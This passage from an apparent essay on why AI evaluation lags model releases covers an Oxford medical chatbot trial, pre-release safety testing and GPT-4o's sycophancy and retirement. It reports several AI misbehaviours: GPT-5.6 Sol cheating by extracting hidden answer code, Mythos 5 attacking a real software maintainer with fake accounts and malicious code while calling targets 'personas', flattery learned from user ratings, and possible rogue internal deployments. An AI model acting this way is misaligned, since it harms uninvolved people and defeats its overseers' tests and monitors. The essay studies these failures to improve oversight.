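| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
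| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's answer included a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using AI models, but had 76% higher odds of naming a relevant condition.

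The team read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. One person mentioned stomach pain but not where it was or how often it came, details that would have suggested gallstones. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants with the same scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to get emergency care. It advised the other to rest in a dark room.

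### How the models became old

The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, and critics soon objected that its models were out of date. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports this objection from Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, and notes that OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 by then. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had phased out the tested model and that newer ones were significantly better at health questions, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article.

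The models were not old when the trial began. GPT-4o had come out in May 2024, three months earlier.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First participants | August 21, 2024 | |
| Last participants | October 14, 2024 | 54 |
| Journal receives the paper | May 4, 2025 | 202 |
| Journal accepts it | October 22, 2025 | 171 |
| Journal publishes it | February 9, 2026 | 110 |

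Collecting the data took less time than the average gap between Claude Opus models. Analysis, writing, review and publication took another 483 days. By publication, GPT-4o was 21 months old, the same as the median lag for randomized trials in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data. In this case at least, the lag came from slow research, not from choosing an old model.

The dates also show how the 180-day guess can go wrong. If the researchers had not stated when they ran the trial, the audit's rule would have dated it to August 13, 2025. The audit would then have compared their models with the best ones from that month, when GPT-5 came out, although the last participant had finished ten months earlier.

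### Does the finding outlast the models?

A common reply to the critics is that the trial was mainly about people, who change more slowly than AI models. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*) that the AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and no new model will change that. Doctors handle the problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

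OpenAI told the *Times* that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to respond with a follow-up question than the earlier version. That should help when a patient leaves something out, but the figure doesn't measure whether patients end up better informed.

Follow-up questions would help less with the other failure, in which people heard a correct suggestion and didn't use it. A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds of conversations but in barely a third of participants' answers. Correct suggestions were hard to pick out, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions. A newer model that makes fewer wrong suggestions could help here as well. Both failures therefore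 depend on the model as well as the user, and the reply to the critics is only partly right. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but said it was unclear whether people using them would do any better.

Their comparison of the trial with quicker tests may remain valid for longer. They scored each model on medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the model. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while its users scored below 20%. The team also replaced the participants with an AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they had difficulty with different scenarios.

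In the cattle breeders' formula, an early measure that doesn't correlate with the outcome produces no gain, however fast it is. The Oxford comparison doesn't establish that medical exams are such a measure. It mostly compares scenarios, whereas someone choosing a model needs to know whether exam scores rank the models correctly, and three models with similar results are too few to show whether they do.

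Gringras and Salahshoor write of their own audit, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They didn't rerun any of the studies they covered, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model. That probably depends on the kind of finding. A finding that a model can do a task tends to last, because its successors usually can too, but a finding that it can't may no longer hold after the next release. It is harder to predict whether safety findings will hold, because a developer may fix one fault and introduce another.

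A late trial can also affect selection even if it didn't evaluate any current model. Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the *Times* that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do. A developer can follow that advice in its next model. OpenAI's newer models ask more questions, though there is no evidence that the Oxford trial was the reason.

### Saying exactly what was tested

The easiest remedy is for researchers to state which model they used and when. Medical journals already have guidelines on this. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for trials of AI, includes the version of the algorithm. Yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version or similar detail for only half of the randomized trials that named a model, against 83% of studies that compare models with one another. They searched only titles and abstracts, so some of the trials probably give the version in the full text. They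 suggest that journals check for the version when researchers submit a paper.

Under TRIPOD-LLM, a newer checklist for language models, researchers are expected to report the model's name and version and, for models that can't be downloaded, the dates of testing. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) includes a completed copy. One item is for reporting any update to the model and how well it performed afterward. The team marked this as not applicable because they hadn't updated any model themselves. On that reading, the item doesn't cover successors the developer releases after the study.

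Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist of their own, VERSIO-AI, for the many studies that simply try out an existing model on a task. They want journals to reject papers that leave out any of three items:

- the exact version of the model
- whether the claim is about the best AI available or only a particular class of model
- whether the model's reasoning mode was on, if it has one

A reasoning mode lets a model work through a problem at length before answering, which can greatly change its results. Only 21% of the full papers on such models reported whether it was on. Reporting all three items would take about two sentences. The separate specification for the checklist has a different rule, that journals would reject papers lacking the version or the test date, and the two researchers haven't yet reconciled them. The test date seems well worth requiring, since its absence makes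 their own estimate so uncertain.

Better labels let readers work out how many successors have come out since, and let anyone who wants to repeat the test see exactly what to compare, although they don't make a study more current.

### Replacing the model during a trial

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model partway through. The trial would then test, for example, whether giving patients an AI assistant helps them choose the right care, rather than whether GPT-4o in particular does. Some regulators similarly approve planned changes to medical software in advance.

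A hypothetical 18-month trial could compare 600 people who use an assistant with 600 who don't. The researchers would switch to the newest model every six months, so 200 people would use each of three models. They would recruit people for both groups throughout, because otherwise they might mistake a change in the public's habits for an effect of the new model. If about 43% of people chose the right action, the margin of error would be roughly 4 percentage points for all 600 assistant users and 7 points for the 200 who used any one model. The results would therefore be fairly precise for assistants in general and less so for each model. If a new model came out every two months, the last one in the trial would be six to eight months old when data collection ended, compared with at least eighteen months old if the researchers had never switched.

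The main danger is that researchers could miss a harmful model by looking only at the average. Suppose 43% of people without an assistant choose correctly. Two of the models raise this to 53% and the third lowers it to 33%. The average across the three is about 46%, which looks like a small benefit even though one model does serious harm. Researchers would need to check each model's results separately as they came in, and to decide beforehand what results would lead them to withdraw a model.

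This design also can't shorten the delay between the last participant and publication, which in the Oxford trial made up about 90% of the time from first participant to publication. Posting results as a preprint would help more than changing the model.

### Rerunning the test on successors

Repeating a trial with a new model takes much less work than designing a new one. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios, data and code, so another team could start with most of the preparation done. The original team paid participants £2.25 each, or roughly £3,000 in total, not counting staff and doctors' time. If the rerun took 54 days, as the original did, and the results were posted soon afterward, people could learn how a new model performs with real users while it was still on sale.

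A rerun would also help researchers estimate k, the correlation between a model's quality and its successor's. If users of a newer model did about as badly as those in the trial, the Oxford result would deserve more weight than its critics have given it.

The new team would need a new control group. Few people saw AI-written summaries in search results when the Oxford researchers collected their data, but a control group using a search engine today may get AI advice without asking for it. The team would also need some new scenarios. The Oxford researchers wrote theirs from scratch so that the models couldn't have seen them in training, but the scenarios are now public, and developers may have trained later models on them. Researchers who expect to repeat a test could publish some of the scenarios and keep the rest private to test future models.

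## Safety testers: days to examine a model before release

Safety testers can work much faster than medical researchers, because developers often let them examine a model before the public gets it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for bad conduct, such as ignoring the limits of a task. Some work for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and others for independent organizations such as METR, an American nonprofit. If they finish before the release date, the developer can still delay or change the model. But they get little time before release, and some of their most useful findings have come months afterward.

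### What testers do with their time

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. It also gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. Once a tester has the model, they connect it to software that lets it work on tasks, and adjust that software until the model performs near its best. After running the tasks, ideally several times each, the tester reads the records of what the model did and writes up the results. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

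A tester who is short of time can still produce a score. The easiest steps to cut are adjusting the test software to the model, repeating the runs and reading the transcripts, and skipping each one causes a different mistake. Poorly adjusted software makes a model look weaker than it is, while skipping the transcripts can make it look stronger because cheating goes unnoticed. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted such attempts, which it first had to find.

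Testers who cut repeat runs can easily miss behavior that occurs only occasionally. Suppose one run of a long task takes 20 hours. The table shows how likely a tester is to see a behavior at least once, depending on how often it occurs.

| Access | Runs finished | Occurs in 1 run in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, five runs at once | 80 | 55% | 98% | almost 100% |
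| 14 days, one run at a time | 16 | 15% | 56% | 97% |
| 3 days, five runs at once | 15 | 14% | 54% | 96% |
| 3 days, one run at a time | 3 | 3% | 14% | 49% |

A usage limit can reduce the testing a tester gets done as much as a short deadline can. For example, two weeks with one run at a time allows about as much testing as three days with five runs at a time.

### From weeks to days

Testers complain about both. In July 2026, some of them told reporters for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. The tests have also become more expensive, because longer tasks use more computing power. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced these problems to the fact that companies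 grant access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. (Governments have begun to arrange early access of their own.)

Published dates give a less complete picture. Lucas Sato of METR mentioned an interim report on GPT-5 that METR gave OpenAI on August 1, 2025. METR (2025) also assessed the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release that November. The later dates come from METR's publication list and the reviews themselves.

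| Subject | METR's work | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | Interim report to OpenAI | 6 days before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Evaluation and risk assessment | Before release |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk | 35 days after release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Five capability tasks | 10 business days of access before release |
| Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026 | Review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research | 113 days after July 15 |

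Only the Opus 5.5 row gives the length of a testing window, so we can't confirm from the table that windows have shrunk. In that window of two working weeks, METR (2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not assess whether Opus 5.5 was well behaved. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

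The reviews that came after release examined the developer's reasoning in more depth. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a risk report Anthropic wrote in February did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model that had a small sample and overly coarse questions. Opus 4.7 had been out for three weeks by then, but a criticism of the method also applies to the next report, so it was less outdated than a test score for Opus 4.6 would have been.

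The November review is a clearer case of harm from delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came 113 days after July 15, too late to serve as an early warning, and Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime.

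### The July test of Mythos 5

UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 shows that a tester can raise an alarm quickly but take a long time to explain it. In a cybersecurity exercise, the institute had several models try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access, and they ran with some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that models took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm.

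| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 24 | Anthropic launches Opus 5 | −4 |
| July 28 | UK AISI discovers the activity and contains it within about an hour | 0 |
| August 4 | UK AISI publishes its first report | 7 |
| August 31 | Anthropic announces changes to its security and alignment work | 34 |
| September 22 | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 | 56 |
| October 23 | UK AISI and Anthropic publish their investigations of the model's conduct | 87 |

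Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas," as if they were part of the exercise. The October investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined whether it had made an honest mistake. A model on a long task periodically summarizes its work so far. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue, with simulated responses to everything it did. In separate runs, they asked it whether an attack would harm anyone.

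With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Yet it still attacked in every run the team observed, even with 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Asking the model what it thinks of an action would have given the wrong answer here. A tester with three days of access would still have an obvious reason to choose that method, because asking takes seconds and watching a model work may take a day.

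The model's justifications were also poor. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The team listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and found them more often in Mythos 5's answers than in any other tested model's. All of them pointed to the maintainer being simulated, a conclusion that let the model carry on.

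By October, Anthropic had newer models, and the institute tested those as well. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. These included Opus 5, two OpenAI models, and Mythos 5.1, the direct successor to Mythos 5. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, produced no attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it did better partly because it recognized that it might be in an alignment test, while Anthropic gives more credit to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) also describes this disagreement.

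### What a report can change after 87 days

The October report came out 31 days after Opus 5.5, too late for the public to use it in judging that launch. But the institute had shared and discussed findings with Anthropic during the investigation, so a developer can learn of findings well before they are published.

Mythos 5 was still in use. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offered it only to invited customers doing defensive security work, so the company could still have restricted or withdrawn it. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, and it has searched some 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar conduct.

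Some of the most important changes came before October. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described tighter containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside evaluators. But a quick response depends on a quick diagnosis, which may be wrong. On July 30, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during tests that were meant to have no internet access. It called them closer to operational failures because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. If the company had stopped at the first diagnosis, it might have fixed only the test environment and not the model.

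The same investigation turned up a fourth incident, which had happened in January during a test of an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it only in August, after releasing Opus 4.6 and three successors in the same line. Even a developer with full access to its own records can evidently take seven months to find an incident.

The findings in the October report most likely to last are about methods, because they also apply to models that didn't exist in July. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's output identifies the setting as simulated. They also warn that a model's invalid reasoning can mislead the software that monitors it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the company's Mythos 5 incident for this reason.

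### How tests wear out

One reason good tests become less useful over time is saturation, when so many models score near the top that the results no longer distinguish them. Suppose two models answer 95% and 97% of 500 questions correctly. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so the second model may not be better. Faulty questions make this worse. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model would normally score 97%, and a model could score higher only by matching some of the mistakes.

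Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, was designed to stay difficult as models improved. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. The tools probably account for some of the gain, but in under two years a model has become able to answer most of a test meant to mark the limits of expert knowledge. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, says that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Armadin, a security company, told Axios that its AI agents had passed every public cybersecurity benchmark within four weeks.

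The second reason is that test questions end up in the training data. A model may then remember an answer instead of working it out:

score = share remembered + (1 − share remembered) × real ability

A model that can really solve 60% of problems and remembers a quarter of the answers scores 70%, which would beat a model that can solve 68% and remembers none. Someone choosing by score would pick the worse model, so memorization makes selection less accurate even while scores rise.

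Both problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark built from real software bugs. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI. Models had seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaderboards based on users' votes have no maximum score for models to reach, because they rank models against one another, but they have other weaknesses.

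Replacing a test that is no longer useful can be expensive. A customer asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000. A benchmark with 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each flaw would lose much of its value once the software's maker fixed it. METR has similar difficulties outside cybersecurity. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

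As tests wear out, it also gets harder to compare a model with its predecessor. The old test may be saturated, and a new one has no earlier results for comparison. Testers could solve this by running both tests on at least one generation of models, but that would take up more of the short time they have before release.

### When a new model can inherit old results

Testers would need less time if they could carry over results from the previous model. As with published research, a finding that a model can do something usually holds for its successors, but findings about what it can't do or how it behaves may not. In Anthropic's replication of its Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so roughly 30% of the time. Applying the old result to the new models would have judged them much too harshly, though the newer rate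 is still alarming.

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full new assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. A model met that threshold after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements in how people trained and used models. If a new Opus model came out every 60 days, three successors could appear within six months. That is acceptable if they differ little, but a rule based on capability can miss a change in behavior.

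Anthropic has also tried to define in advance which future models an assessment would cover. Its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company argued its conclusion also applied to later models within a stated scope. By 2026, Anthropic was publishing broader risk reports, in February and August, that didn't have to coincide with a launch and could consider many models together, including unreleased ones. But a model launched just after a report's cutoff may not be assessed until the next report half a year later, unless the developer checks it separately.

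A reasonable compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of old tests on every new model and carry over only the results that stay the same. UK AISI now has much of what it would need to do this. For the October report, it built 100 simulated scenarios to measure whether a model will attack people unrelated to its task, and ran them on eight models. It could run them again during the first days of access to the next model, and testers could spend the rest of the window on whatever had changed. It would be wise to keep some of the scenarios private, as with those in the Oxford trial.

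Anthropic has added tests of this kind to its pre-release checks, including an exercise with no permitted solution. Its earlier checks had not revealed conduct as serious as Mythos 5's because none of them had combined an impossible task with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Reusing the results of those checks for the next model would have left the same gap in its evaluation.

### Evaluators inside the companies

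Testers can also gain time by starting before a particular model is ready. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The assessors work within agreed limits and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

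METR had already tried this approach in an investigation of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

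METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could make public was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance explains about 80% of the current acceleration. If the estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed is right, test results go out of date about twice as fast as they used to, even if the time between releases stays the same.

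Access mattered to this conclusion. The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that progress was steady apart from one jump, at Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could hold that view. METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and it called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. From the private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

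METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. One conclusion was that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was redacted. Other researchers can't check that analysis, and another evaluator can't repeat the work without the same access.

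The investigation took 85 days from start to publication, about as long as UK AISI took to explain the Mythos 5 incident. The delay matters less here because METR was judging how a company develops models, which changes more slowly than the model on sale. Embedded evaluators can keep up with those changes if they stay, whereas a tester who gets two weeks with each release has to start over every time.

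### Models in use before release

The release date is also a poor deadline for safety testing if a model can do harm before then. Developers' own staff use new models for months before release, often giving them access to valuable code and computers. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, happened while OpenAI's models were undergoing safety testing. Axios reported that Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote afterward that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

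For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16 and was not tied to any launch. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment," meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR did not find that this had happened. A test in the last two weeks before a public launch would come too late to prevent a rogue deployment inside the company.

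Hobbhahn and some other evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training. Testers could examine a version every few weeks, which would give them more time in total and let them report faults while the developer can still change the training. The January incident with Opus 4.6 involved such an early version. If someone had noticed it then, Anthropic could have acted before launching the model on February 5.

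Earlier testing has drawbacks. Later training may change the model's behavior, so testers have to decide which results still apply to the finished version, as they do with successors. Giving more people access to unfinished models also gives attackers more ways to reach them. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its public systems, though the key was only for public models and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. The tests can also be dangerous, as UK AISI found in July. Chan told Axios that tighter containment and monitoring would help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

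## Users: quick ratings, favourite models and sudden retirements

Ordinary users far outnumber researchers and safety testers, and they judge AI models faster. They rate replies, and developers train later versions on the ratings. They also choose among the available models, and some protest when a company withdraws one they like. All of this happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

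| What users do | Time it takes them | How soon it has an effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate a reply | Seconds | At the next update, which came about every ten weeks in GPT-4o's first year |
| Switch to another model | Minutes | At once for that user, over months for the model's total usage |
| Protest a withdrawal | Minutes | OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back after one day and had done so by the fifth |

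### The April 2025 update

The name GPT-4o covered several models, because OpenAI released five major updates in the first year, each with new training. In one stage of that training, the model writes replies to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and helpful, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

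Adding a training signal can change a model's behavior abruptly. Suppose training combines a quality score with a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A frank reply gets 0.8 for quality and 0.6 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.74 |

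Training favors the frank reply until thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings make up half of the total, and then it favors flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it actually used. It believes several changes in the update, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Before launch | Automated tests look good, and users in a small trial like the update. Some expert testers feel that the model is slightly off |
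| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout finishes |
| Sunday, April 27 | After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the model is misbehaving. Late that night they change its standing instructions |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

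The small trial was an A/B test, in which a company gives some users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users who still have the old one. It was a weak check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then tested it partly by counting them. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the test.

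The expert testers came closer to finding the fault, but they mostly worried about tone, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk before, but its launch process didn't test for it. Staff had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because a few experienced people felt uneasy about it. They released it, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. The company has since said it will block a launch over bad behavior even when the A/B tests look good, and it has taken steps to add sycophancy tests.

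### What a quick rating misses

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A flattering reply is pleasant when it arrives, but any harm comes later, when someone acts on bad advice or comes to rely on the model's approval.

Suppose a company tests an update on 10,000 users for a week, and each user rates ten replies. The update raises the share of thumbs-ups from 70% to 72%. Over six weeks, it also leads one user in 200 into a serious mistake, such as quitting a job on the model's encouragement. If the 50 mistakes are spread evenly, about eight happen during the trial. Even if all eight people respond with a thumbs-down, they lower approval by less than 0.01 percentage points (8 ÷ 100,000), compared with the update's two-point gain.

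Running the trial for the full six weeks wouldn't help much. It would cover all 50 mistakes but also collect 600,000 ratings, so the harm would be just as hard to see in the average. To detect it, the company would have to ask people how their decisions had turned out, not just whether they liked a reply. Late ratings can also attach to the wrong reply. Someone who realizes in June that April's advice was bad can only rate the model's June replies, unless they find the old conversation.

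OpenAI said it would start giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. I expect that to help with flattery that people get tired of, but less with dependence, because a person who depends on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it. Measuring long-term satisfaction is also slow. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, cites a study that followed 25 chatbot users for 12 weeks and found that their relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually. If OpenAI had waited 12 weeks for such results before every update, it would have updated GPT-4o less often than it did.

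### GPT-4o's removal and return

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. It gave users no notice period, as Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, and old conversations reopened in the closest version of GPT-5. OpenAI did this partly to get rid of a confusing menu of models.

Users objected within hours when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 all paying users could select it again. Altman called the sudden withdrawal of models that people used in their work "a mistake," according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

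In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people did both. One creative professional called the unannounced loss a huge blow to business. Lai also found that talk of users' rights was more common in posts about losing the choice of model, though this is only a correlation.

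The posts would be worthless as a poll, since they came from just 381 accounts at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. But companies don't average protests as they do ratings, so a few hundred people with a strong grievance can be heard, whereas the 50 people in the example above barely affect an average of 600,000 ratings. However, people protest only about losses they notice and mind, so those who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to campaign against it.

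### Did users select GPT-4o or delay its replacement?

Altman had said that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep the older models. On January 29, 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026).

That figure probably understates demand among people who had a choice, because since August only paying users had been able to select GPT-4o from the menu. If the 0.1% was a share of all users, and one user in twenty paid, it would be 2% of those who could select GPT-4o. Wu also reports that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models partway through a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whatever the user had selected. Some people may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because they kept getting another model.

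GPT-4o's earlier popularity is just as hard to interpret. Wu counts 641 days between its release and its retirement from ChatGPT, and it was the default model for 451 of them. Willison points out that the old menu was so confusing that many people stuck with the default, so high usage during those 451 days was weak evidence that people preferred GPT-4o.

The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. OpenAI says users' feedback also directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities, better support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. If GPT-4o's traits carried over into those successors, users had some success beyond delaying its replacement, though it may not last. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, less than a month after removing GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

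Outsiders also cannot easily check how much of GPT-4o's character its successors kept. As of Wu's August 2026 paper, the newest fixed copy OpenAI offered software developers dated from November 2024, and the company had removed access to the later version in February. Before the retirement, some users tried to build their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

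OpenAI may also have been trying to reduce some of what the protesters valued in GPT-4o. It said GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o included a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance. Altman put the share of users with an unhealthy relationship to ChatGPT at "way under" 1%, according to Fortune (2025). With 700 million weekly users, even 0.1% would be 700,000 people. If the warmth people missed also made some of them dependent, a successor that restores it may bring back some of the dependence, and thumbs-up ratings won't reveal that.

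### Who stays with a model

Most users stay or leave without ever protesting. The largest public study of that behavior is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), from the model-access service OpenRouter. It analyzed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The records include the model, time and cost of each request, but not what anyone wrote. Most of the analysis covers November 2024 to November 2025.

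To measure loyalty, the team grouped users into cohorts by month and counted how many were active with the same model in later months. A user who left and came back counted as active again.

| Model | What happened to its users |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 40% of the June 2025 cohort was active at month 5, well above later cohorts |
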